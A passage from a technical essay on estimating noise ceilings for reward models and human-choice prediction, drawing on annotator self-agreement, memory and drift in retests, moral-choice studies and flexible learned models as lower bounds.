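Golan and colleagues found that the choice of sentences mattered more than the width of this range. The nine models performed about equally well on randomly paired sentences, and even a table of two-word frequencies did fairly well. The researchers then looked for pairs of natural sentences on which two models disagreed. Only GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were not significantly below the lower bound on those pairs. When they altered sentences word by word to increase the disagreement, only GPT-2 was still not significantly below the bound.

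GPT-2 also failed a harder test. The researchers paired natural sentences with altered versions that a model rated at least as likely, and people systematically preferred the natural ones. Every model scored below 50%, far short of the lower bound. These models are all old now, but the method would suit reward models. A model can score near the ceiling on ordinary comparisons and still make large errors on comparisons that researchers choose because plausible models disagree on them.

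Even the upper bound applies only to pooled predictions. In the earlier case of two equal groups with opposite tastes, a model given each person's group can be right 90% of the time, but a majority vote of ten people, five from each group, matches far fewer choices.

Maier and colleagues analysed the equivalent problem in brain data. One common estimator correlates each recording with the average of the others, and a second correlates it with the average of all the recordings, including itself. If the recordings are repeats from one person under identical conditions, the first estimate approaches the true ceiling from below as repeats accumulate, and the second approaches it from above unless the recording being correlated is much less noisy than the rest.

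If each recording comes from a different person, both estimates can converge on the same value below the true ceiling, and adding more people doesn't remove the difference. The value depends on how closely each person's response resembles the average response. In simulations modeled on 16 people watching an episode of *Sherlock*, the supposed upper bound fell below the true ceiling once they included about eight people.

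This bias arises because models of brain activity are usually fitted to each person separately, so they can predict individual differences that averaging across people removes. Maier and colleagues note that the bias does not affect methods that make one prediction for everyone. By the same reasoning, leave-one-person-out bounds suit a pooled reward model but are too low for a personalised one. In the example with self-agreement of 0.85 and inter-annotator agreement of 0.70, these bounds would converge on a value between 70% and 82% as the panel grew, but a personalised model could reach at least 85%.

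A third estimator predicts each person's recording from a fitted combination of everyone else's. It can approach the right answer in principle, because some people resemble each other more than they resemble the average, but it needs long recordings to avoid overfitting. Researchers usually fit a curve to extrapolate its results to an unlimited number of people, but the curve levels off too early. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models often exceed their published ceilings. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting the normalised score as a range, from the raw score to the raw score divided by the bound, capped at 1.

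### Removing inconsistency but keeping disagreement

A developer may care less about predicting the next choice than about how many people would, on reflection, agree with a model's decision. To measure that agreement, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates each annotator's "primary label", the one they would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their answers. It then scores a classifier against those labels instead of the majority verdict.

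The method first estimates the flip rate, f, which is the chance that an annotator gives a label other than their primary one. With two labels, an annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer with probability 2f(1 − f). Setting this equal to the observed rate of self-disagreement, 1 − A, gives

f = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

One of Gordon and colleagues' datasets contains 1.8 million online comments that people rated as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeat ratings. They grouped the comments by how much annotators disagreed and calculated a flip rate for each group. Where 55–60% of annotators chose the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. The formula for the flip rate is one minus the upper end of the earlier accuracy range, so it gives the lowest average flip rate compatible with the repeats. If some annotators in the group were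 certain and others were guessing, the true average could be as high as 29.1%.

The next step removes the flips from the observed labels. If a share s of annotators call a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is toxic is

(s − f) / (1 − 2f)

Random flips pull every split towards 50–50, and the method corrects for this. With a flip rate of 17.6%, it changes an observed 60–40 split to roughly 65–35. If the flip rate exceeds the minority's observed share, the method counts the whole minority as noise and sets the split to 100–0.

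Gordon and colleagues drew ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and scored a neural network trained to detect toxicity against all of them. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 on the original majority labels to 0.726 on the corrected individual labels. ROC AUC is the probability that the model rates a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, and 0.5 is chance. The share of toxic labels that the network detected fell from 83% to 50%.

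They also scored an "oracle" that always predicts the majority label, to find out how much of this fall was unavoidable. The oracle would get a perfect score on an ordinary test set.

| Task | Measure | Oracle against raw individual labels | Oracle after removing estimated flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
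| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of words | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The neural network's AUC of 0.726 is almost as high as the oracle's 0.734, so most of its apparent drop in performance came from the change of test. The oracle's AUC fell from 1 to 0.697 when individual labels replaced majority labels, and removing the estimated flips raised it by only 0.037. By this estimate, inconsistency caused very little of the oracle's drop, and most of the disagreement about toxicity was between people with stable but different opinions.

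Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which is true for accuracy but not for AUC. The oracle outputs only yes or no, whereas a model with graded scores could rank contested comments between the clearly toxic and the clearly harmless ones and get a higher AUC. The network may therefore have room to improve by more than 0.008.

The flip rates are also uncertain. For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues used a recommender algorithm to predict each annotator's labels and treated its errors as flips. On the adult-content data, which included repeats, this method gave an average flip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from the repeats themselves. The credibility result's rise from 49.1% to 62.6% relies entirely on the recommender, so it may be wrong by a wide margin.

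They tested the whole method on 577 comments that some annotators had rated at least three times, using each annotator's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction removed 27% of the difference between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy based on those labels, and 36% of the corresponding difference in AUC.

The method also makes it possible to estimate how often two people's stable opinions match. If everyone has the same flip rate on every comparison, this rate, B*, satisfies

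2B* − 1 = (2B − 1) / (2A − 1)

With self-agreement of 0.85 and inter-annotator agreement of 0.70, B* is about 0.79, so two people would still disagree on about a fifth of comparisons even if they never flipped their choices.

### Agreement in preference data for language models

Early results from reward models for language models seem to support the idea of a cap. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that the people who compared replies agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their reward models correctly predicted the choices of the people who supplied the training data about 72% of the time, and other people's choices about 70% of the time.

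If the comparisons were similar in both measurements, inter-annotator agreement of 73% puts the ceiling on pooled accuracy between 73% and 84%. These models were then at least slightly below the ceiling and may have been more than ten points below it, so they were not necessarily close to the best possible accuracy. The ceiling for a personalised model could have been higher, but finding out would have required annotators to judge the same pairs more than once.

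More recent datasets also record how strongly each person prefers a reply. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether preference strength predicts agreement in HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons from Nvidia. Its annotators rate each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). The researchers held out one annotator's judgment at a time and kept only cases where at least two other annotators remained and all preferred the same reply. They then checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too.

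| Average strength among the other annotators | Held-out judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Above 1.5 and below 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 4.3 points. Strength ratings therefore carry some information about how predictable a choice is. This supports the earlier suggestion to order comparisons by strength rating before estimating a ceiling.

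The agreement rates are far higher than the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported, partly because of the design. If three people split two to one, the comparison counts only once, when the dissenter is held out, because otherwise the remaining two disagree. A unanimous comparison counts three times. The totals imply that the test used 2,467 comparisons with three judgments each, and that 118 of them had a dissenter. Pairwise agreement across all 2,467 comparisons was therefore 96.8%, compared with 98.4% for the held-out judgments.

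Even 96.8% may not describe how often people agree when they first compare two replies. Nobody dissented in nearly 4,000 judgments in the top two groups, which is suspicious. Filtering the judgments before release could produce this pattern. For example, if a dataset kept only judgments within two points of each other, a slight preference for one reply could appear alongside a slight preference for the other, but never alongside a strong one.

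Taken at face value, pairwise agreement of 96.8% would put the pooled accuracy ceiling at 97–98%, and a reward model that predicted 85% of the judgments would fall well short of it. If the release excluded contested judgments, that ceiling applies only to the comparisons and annotators that remained. Developers would need the original, unfiltered judgments to estimate a ceiling for ordinary users. They would also need some repeated judgments from the same people, which this test did not include, to know how much a personalised model could gain.

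## When a repeated choice is not an independent draw

The ceilings so far assume that the two choices in a repeat pair are independent draws from the same choice probability, p. People break this assumption when they copy an answer they remember. This makes them look more predictable than they are, so the ceiling is too high and a good reward model appears to miss structure. Their p can also change between the two occasions, because they change their minds, get tired or see the options in a different layout. This usually makes them look less predictable than they are, so the ceiling is too low and a mediocre reward model appears to have no room to improve.

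### Memory

Suppose a person recalls and copies their first answer with probability q, and otherwise chooses afresh. If A is their true self-agreement, then

observed self-agreement = q + (1 − q)A

In the running example, A is 67.7%. If people copied their earlier answer one time in five, the observed value would be 74.1%, and the earlier formula would put the accuracy ceiling between 74.1% and 84.7%, although the true ceiling is 73.3%. The apparent floor for squared error would fall from 0.162 to 0.129, so even a perfect model would seem to have room for improvement.

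Copying adds q(1 − A) to self-agreement, so it inflates self-agreement most in toss-ups and hardly at all in clear comparisons. Researchers who know q can solve for A. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favored the same reply after three days in 68.0% of comparisons. If they copied 10% of their answers, their true self-agreement was 64.4%.

There is evidence from survey research on how large q might be. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked 115 students and former students how easy they found it to deal with problems in their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they asked participants whether they remembered their answer and had everyone try to reproduce it. Of those who said they remembered, 66% reproduced it correctly, as did 49% of the others, presumably because their opinion had not changed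 or they guessed well. Schwarz and colleagues attribute the 17-point difference to memory.

The copying rate in the formula can be higher than this difference, because some people who remember their answer would have given it again anyway. If the people who claimed to remember would also have matched 49% of the time without memory, then a third of them (17/51), or 22% of all participants, must really have remembered. The table applies the same calculation to a 1990 Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris and to *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023), which tested 3,809 members of a German panel.

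| Study | Interval | Correct if they claimed to remember | Correct if they did not | Implied share of everyone who remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Meurs and Saris | 9 minutes | 70% | 36% | 38–45% |
| Schwarz and colleagues | 20 minutes | 66% | 49% | 22% |
| Rettig and Struminskaya | 4 months | 34% | 27% | 3% |

These shares are only a rough guide to q. People can remember an answer without copying it, and those who say they remember may hold firmer opinions. But people probably remember which of two replies they picked more easily than a point on an 11-point scale. The studies also used different questions, so time may not explain all of the decline.

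Waiting a little longer within a session may not help much. Schwarz and colleagues found no decline in correct answers as the interval grew from 11 to 29 minutes. To interfere with memory, they also had half of the participants spend a minute judging the grammar of sentences that reused fragments of the original question. This had no detectable effect on how many participants reproduced their answer.

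### Drift

Suppose instead that nobody copies, but that a person's choice probability moves from p₁ in one session to p₂ in the next. The chance that they pick the same option in both sessions is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Subtracting this from their average self-agreement within the two sessions gives

agreement within sessions − agreement between sessions = mean of (p₁ − p₂)²

For example, if p falls from 0.8 to 0.6 from one session to the next, average agreement within sessions is 60% and agreement between them is 56%. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the change in p, so a large change in p can reduce agreement only slightly. A change of 10 percentage points lowers it by one point.

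The algebra for disagreement between people also applies to disagreement between one person's sessions. Agreement within a session sets the ceiling for a model that is given the person's current state of mind. Agreement between sessions sets a lower ceiling, for a model that must predict the same choice in every session.

Drift is also a reason to spread each person's training choices over several sessions. Suppose p fluctuates around a stable average, with a mean squared change of D between sessions. A model that has learned p perfectly from one session will have a squared error D above the floor in later sessions, whereas a model that has learned the person's long-run average will be only D/2 above it.

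Drift and memory are hard to tell apart. If people copy their answers within a session but forget them before the next, agreement will be higher within sessions than between them, even if p never changes. In the running example, copying one answer in five would create a gap of 6.5 percentage points. Someone who attributed that gap to drift would conclude that p typically moves by 25 percentage points between sessions.

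### Fatigue, learning and layout

Tired people may answer some questions at random. If they do so for a fifth of the repeats but none of the original questions, the amount by which self-agreement exceeds 50% shrinks by a fifth. In the running example, self-agreement falls from 67.7% to 64.1%, which is too low for judging predictions of choices made before people tire. If the test choices come from long sessions, the repeats should come from equally long ones.

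Learning can make the estimated ceiling too high or too low. People who settle on a rule as they work become more consistent, so a ceiling estimated from two late answers is too high for early choices. An early answer and a late one may disagree because the rule changed, and a ceiling estimated from that pair is then too low. In repeated bandit games, people learn from the payoff of each choice, so the choice probability p changes by design.

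A change of layout between repeats works like drift. In the earlier case, people choose A with probability 0.95 when it appears first and 0.55 when it appears second. A model that doesn't receive the order can reach 75% accuracy, which corresponds to self-agreement of 62.5%. The self-agreement researchers observe depends on how they order the options across repeats.

| Order in the repeat | Observed self-agreement | Implied range for the accuracy ceiling |
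|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 70.5% | 70.5–82.0% |
| Always reversed | 54.5% | 54.5–65.0% |
| Random each time | 62.5% | 62.5–75.0% |

Always reversing the response order on the repeat gives a range that excludes the true ceiling, because every repeat pair combines opposite position biases. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the responses in its repeat pairs and still found high consistency, so position probably mattered little there. Randomizing the order each time is safer and gives the correct self-agreement for a model that doesn't know the order.

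### Choosing who should get a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as number of dependents, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 comparisons in each of three to five sessions, about 45 hours apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions.

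Participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other. Subtracting these percentages from 100% does not give self-agreement, because Keswani and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that match their most frequent one. Someone who picks the same patient in eight of ten presentations is 80% stable, but only 29 of the 45 possible pairs of answers match (64%).

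As with the accuracy ceiling, an average gives only a range for self-agreement unless the spread of stability between people is known. With six to ten answers per person, self-agreement was between 62% and 78% on the least stable comparison and between 86% and 93% on the most stable one.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by the same group, allows a closer conversion because it reports the spread of stability. Its analysis covered 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the second, participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks, with six comparisons repeated twice per session. Average stability was above 99% for the three comparisons the researchers had designed to be uncontroversial. The table shows the other three.

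| Controversial comparison | Average stability | Self-agreement after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85.8% | 77–79% |
| Second | 86.4% | 78–80% |
| Third | 87.9% | 81–82% |

Two answers from the same person therefore differed about a fifth of the time, which is more than the reported instability of 12–14%. Stability is closer to the accuracy ceiling for a model with data on the person, although chance majorities inflate it slightly.

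In the second comparison, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues warn that people's instability makes it hard to be sure which patient the group prefers, but most of the disagreement was between people. Two different people agreed about 50% of the time, while the same person repeated their own choice close to 79% of the time. A model that received only the patients' features could be right at most 53% of the time on this comparison. If people rarely copied their earlier answers, a model that also received the person's identity could reach at least 78%.

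Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In the second comparison, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People's choices were also less stable when a model fitted to all their choices gave the two patients similar scores. We would expect both results if p is closer to 0.5 in difficult comparisons.

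Boerstler and colleagues also conclude that people changed how they made decisions between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons. Control models fitted to choices generated by a fixed rule agreed on 89%. But the fixed rule never chose at random, and random choices would produce different models in each session even if a person's p stayed constant. To isolate drift, the control would need to include random choices at a realistic rate. Keswani and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found that agreement between a person's session models declined as the time between sessions grew. The rank correlation was weak (−0.12), but random choice alone would not produce it.

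### What instability did to the models' predictions

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well models predicted each person's choices. They split participants at the median twice, once by the stability of their repeated answers and once by the stability of their session models. They fitted a small neural network to each person's choices. Like a reward model, it scored the patients and turned the difference between their scores into a probability. These networks' error rate was 0.16 higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 0.05, but its error rate was higher than the small networks' in every group.

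Much of this gap may be irreducible. People whose choices vary more have lower noise ceilings, so any model would predict their choices less accurately. The paper reports no ceiling for either group, so it can't show how much of the extra error a better model would remove. The grouping is also partly circular because one of its two measures depends on fitting models to the same people's choices. People whose choices such models fit poorly were therefore likely to be placed in the unstable group.

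Drift seems to account for only a small part. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error for the least stable group grew with time in three of four cases. Their regressions imply that the error rose by one to four percentage points between the first and last of these later choices. But the sessions spanned two weeks at most, and preferences may change more over months.

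The published stability scores pool repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, so they mix ordinary noise with drift and possibly memory. The design would allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of repeats. If choices were no more consistent within sessions than between them, neither drift nor short-term memory could have had much effect on the scores.

### Inconsistent ratings of AI replies

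Datasets used to train AI assistants rarely contain deliberate repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An accurate answer about geocaching received both 89 and 15 from the same person.

The researchers classified 44 cases in which an annotator had given ratings at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

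All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so these proportions don't show how common inconsistencies are. The researchers started with 683 pairs of similar items, of which 136 received clearly different ratings. In more than half of those 136, the replies differed, so different ratings may have been reasonable. Even when the replies were identical, the conversations before them may have differed. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

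A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three of the pairs equivalent, and ratings within those pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

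Some of that variation would not be noise for a reward model. On average, annotators rated the first version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful than the second. A model that reads the prompt could learn this effect of wording, even if its developers don't want it to. Ratings of reworded prompts therefore can't replace ratings of exact repeats for estimating a noise ceiling.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this relationship may be an artifact of the scale, since people who rate nearly every prompt close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Either way, filtering by consistency changes whose judgments the dataset and any ceiling based on it represent.

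### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

The most important objection for noise ceilings, among several that Ghafouri and colleagues consider, is that richer statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator their own parameters. They reply that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on context, and that standard noise models work poorly when errors are biased in one direction.

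*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table for each annotator, showing how often they give each answer when the true preference is for one reply, for the other or for neither. The table can represent an annotator who leans in one direction. But the method assumes that each comparison has one true preference, so it will count some stable differences in taste as errors and cannot be used to set a noise ceiling for a personalised model.

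Averaging over a large dataset cancels independent errors but not shared biases, and it doesn't make one person's next choice more predictable. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. That finding fits the slow, unstable answers in the kidney study.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that repeats cost money, but say that repeating a small subset would be informative. They also concede that human feedback may become less important as developers rely more on verifiable rewards and synthetic data, although it still matters for safety and personalization. They accept that nobody knows how common these problems are across datasets, or whether filtering annotators would produce better reward models.

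### Noise or a change of mind

Someone who makes dozens of decisions about which patients should get a kidney may come to think that past crimes shouldn't count. Their later answers will then contradict their earlier ones because they have reconsidered. For prediction, this is drift in p, which a model can track if it is given the person's recent choices.

If a person has revised their view, their answers should switch once and stay there, whereas random choices should be scattered. One sequence is weak evidence, because if someone chooses each of two patients three times in random order, there is a one in ten chance that all three choices of one patient will come first. With hundreds of people, researchers could test whether single switches are more common than chance predicts. Agreement between sessions can also fall below 50%. Apart from sampling error, this is impossible if choices are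 independent and p stays fixed.

Evidence of a lasting change doesn't show whether the change was good. In the kidney study, participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or may have worked out what they cared about. In the first case, a developer might prefer the early choices, and in the second, the later ones. We can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons.

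The opposite problem arises when someone is indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person may pick different patients on different days while following a stable rule that ranks them equally. The noise ceiling is the same for this person as for someone torn between strong considerations, since p is about 0.5 for both, but only the torn person might reach a firm view after more thought.

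Before estimating a ceiling, developers therefore need to decide which choices the reward model should predict. If the target is what people would choose on reflection, quick first answers and quick repeats don't measure its ceiling. One option is to show people their conflicting answers after the final session and ask which they stand by. This requires an extra judgment, which people would have to repeat to provide a ceiling for the reflective answers.

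### Designing a retest

A good retest repeats comparisons both within and between sessions, with at least two presentations in each of two sessions. If people no longer copy remembered answers by the next session and are equally alert throughout, memory makes agreement within sessions too high, drift makes agreement between sessions too low, and the true self-agreement at a given time lies between the two. For example, if people agree with themselves 80% of the time within sessions and 72% between them, the squared-error floor is between 0.10 and 0.14, and the accuracy ceiling is between 72% and 89%.

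Researchers should put at least several days between sessions and vary the interval. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which health questionnaires were about equally reliable after two days and after two weeks, but this may not hold for preferences. Agreement falls over time both because people forget their first choices and because their preferences drift. If agreement is the same after two days as after two weeks, neither memory nor preferences are likely to have changed much in between. If it falls, researchers can't tell from agreement alone which was responsible. It would help to ask people at the end of the study whether they remember their first choices, and to have them try to reproduce them.

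Repeats should look like any other question. Researchers can scatter them among new comparisons on similar topics, since van Meurs and Saris found that this made people forget their answers sooner. They should also randomise which option appears first each time and record the order. They can shuffle features or other details too, if the original test did. Repeats should fall at varied points in the session to balance the effects of fatigue.

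The repeated comparisons should be a random sample of the test set. Keswani and colleagues chose six that had produced widely varying levels of agreement in a pilot. That was sensible for studying what makes people's choices unstable, but the average over those six doesn't estimate self-agreement on the other comparisons. The sample of people may also be skewed, because only a third of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, and those who kept returning may have been unusually conscientious.

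Finally, measuring drift takes many repeats. With 1,000 independent pairs of each kind, the difference between within-session and between-session agreement would have a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points, as large as the effect of a 20-point change in p. A small retest can reveal severe memory effects or large changes of mind, but it can't establish that p stayed fixed.

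## Estimating the ceiling with flexible learned models

Most choice datasets contain too few exact repeats to measure self-agreement, so researchers often train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on a large number of choices and treat its score on held-out choices as the noise ceiling. This score is a lower bound on the true ceiling, because no model's expected score on new data can exceed the best possible score for the inputs it receives. If a network's expected accuracy is 72%, the true ceiling is at least 72%. The other 28% of choices aren't necessarily noise, because a better network might predict some of them.

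Repeat pairs set an upper limit on the same quantity. In the running example, self-agreement of 67.7% puts the accuracy ceiling between 67.7% and 79.7%, and a network with 72% accuracy would raise the lower end to 72%. The log-likelihood ceiling is between −0.727 and −0.647 bits per choice, and a network that scored −0.710 would narrow that range by about a fifth. For squared error, repeats already give an exact floor, so a network only helps to check it. An error well below that floor could mean that the network received inputs that changed between the repeats.

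The lower bound holds for expected scores, but a measured score can exceed the ceiling by chance. This becomes more likely if researchers train many networks and report whichever does best on the test set, so they should use separate data to choose the network.

If a flexible network predicts choices clearly better than a reward model that receives the same inputs, the reward model is missing structure in those choices. If the two score about the same, both may be near the ceiling, or both may be missing the same patterns.

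### A board game and 9,831 pairs of gambles

In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) analysed 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million people playing against a computer in a mobile app. Even with this much data, most positions after the early game occurred only once, so the ceiling could not be estimated from repeated choices.

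They trained 25 networks of increasing size until larger ones stopped improving. The largest predicted 41.7% of the moves in held-out games. Its average negative log-likelihood was 1.87 nats per move, equivalent to choosing among about 6.5 equally likely moves. A cognitive model, in which players search a few moves ahead and sometimes overlook things, predicted 34.9% of the moves with a loss of 2.17 nats. The cognitive model had already been tested extensively, but it still missed at least 0.30 nats of structure per move.

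Kuperwajs and colleagues call the network's performance a reasonable upper bound on how well any model can explain the moves. The plateau makes it plausible that the network is close to the ceiling, but all 25 networks had the same basic design and may have missed the same things. Researchers could partly check this by comparing the network's predictions for the opening move with the observed frequencies. Users always moved first, so nearly 11 million games began with a choice on the same empty board, enough to give almost exact probabilities.

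In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles, though others often describe the dataset as about 13,000 problems. The researchers trained networks on about 9,000 problems to predict the share of people who chose each gamble, and tested them on the rest. They correctly describe the resulting estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound on the best possible performance.

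| Model | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned curve for the value of money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with learned curves for money and probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of simple theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

The mixture model switches between two curves for money and two for probability, depending on the gambles. Peterson and colleagues designed it after examining where the unrestricted network predicted choices better than the older theories did. It predicted choice rates about as well as the network and needed less data.

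Theories designed by people beat the networks when the dataset was only as large as those from earlier experiments. A ceiling learned from a small dataset can therefore be lower than an existing model's score. If a developer trains a flexible network on a few thousand comparisons, the resulting "ceiling" may reflect the size of the dataset more than human noise.

Some of their networks scored each gamble separately and turned the difference in scores into a probability, as a reward model does with replies. Letting the network consider both gambles together produced the largest improvement of any step, so the value people placed on a gamble depended on the alternative. If people judge replies in the same way, no model that scores each reply separately can capture all the structure in their choices, however much data it has.

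### Looking for the pattern a theory lacks

A learned ceiling can also show where a theory fails. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose improving a theory by looking at the cases where it disagrees most with a flexible model. The theory should have got these right, because the flexible model shows that they were predictable. The theory's largest errors are less useful, because in a big dataset many of them are choices that nobody could have predicted.

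The reasoning is easiest to follow in squared error. As before, a theory's squared error on observed choices is the mean of (p − m)², where m is now the theory's prediction, plus the noise variance. If f is the flexible model's prediction, the theory's squared difference from it is

mean of (f − m)² = mean of (p − m)² + mean of (f − p)² + 2 × mean of (p − m)(f − p)

The first term on the right is the theory's true error, which researchers want to find. If the flexible model's errors are unrelated to the theory's, the last term is zero. In that case, comparing the theory with the flexible model is better than comparing it with the data whenever the flexible model's squared error, (f − p)², is smaller on average than the noise.

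That condition is easy to meet for single choices. In the running example the noise variance is 0.162, so the flexible model's root-mean-square error against the true probability only has to be under 40 percentage points. If 100 people judge each comparison, the noise variance of the choice rate is a hundredth as large, and the error must be under four points. The method therefore suits preference data, in which few people judge each comparison.

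Agrawal and colleagues applied it to 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Their theory gave each kind of person or animal a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Its predictions differed most from a neural network's in dilemmas between people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. The theory often predicted that participants would spare the animals, because the two penalties together outweighed the higher value it gave people. The researchers added a rule that favors humans over animals, and others they found the same way, which raised the theory's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, equal to the network's.

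They also found that participants seemed not to extend the rule about humans to criminals. In a new experiment, participants saved criminals over dogs less often than they saved other people over dogs, by 11% to 28%. This is good evidence that the method can find real patterns.

This example is weaker evidence against using the raw data than the paper suggests. The theory's largest error was on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the outlier to noise, but with 649 independent answers, chance would typically move the rate by less than two points. A fault in the data, or many answers from one user, is a likelier cause. On another dilemma where the theory had one of its largest errors, the observed rate among 2,671 participants was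 29.2%, while the network predicted 34.6% and the theory 76.0%. If the answers were independent, the observed rate was more accurate than the network's prediction. The researchers would have found the same problem with the theory from either figure.

A theory that matches the network may still be incomplete. A lookup table achieved 80.4%, but that figure is too high because the table was tested on the same data used to fill it. The ceiling for a model that receives only the dilemma is therefore probably between 76.8% and 80.4%.

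In four-in-a-row, Kuperwajs and colleagues ranked positions by how much the network's predicted probabilities differed from the cognitive model's. They noticed that the cognitive model often overlooked moves needed to prevent an immediate defeat, because it discarded them before searching further. Fixing this and adding a preference for opening in the corners reduced the prediction loss by 0.031 nats, about a tenth of the gap. A third change brought no further gain, so most of the gap remained unexplained.

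In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the method to small experiments. They fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model with 70 billion parameters on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a written transcript of the session so far.

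In one experiment, fewer than 100 people chose between pairs of products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A second language model proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues inspected the ten choices where Centaur most outperformed this rule. In these, people had picked a product with fewer positive ratings but a positive rating from a better expert. A revised rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

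Ranking single choices in this way brings back some of the noise. Suppose the flexible model gives A a probability of 70% and the theory gives it 30%. The flexible model's log-likelihood is 0.85 nats better than the theory's if the person picks A and 0.85 nats worse if they pick B. The same disagreement can therefore appear at the top or the bottom of the list depending on what the person happened to choose. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by ranking comparisons according to the difference between the two predictions.

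### Random behavior or the wrong model

When a theory predicts one person worse than another, the first person may be choosing more randomly or following a strategy that the theory doesn't describe. In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) tried to distinguish these cases with recurrent networks, which process a sequence of choices in order. If the network predicts someone much better than the theory does, the theory is probably wrong for that person. If it does no better, the person may be choosing more randomly.

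They first tested this on 300 simulated players of a two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next and players learn from rewards. The players followed three strategies with varying amounts of randomness. For each strategy, the network predicted choices better than every other model except the one that had generated them. In about 86% of cases, comparing the network with a single theory correctly identified whether a player followed that theory, versus 70% for a simpler statistical model.

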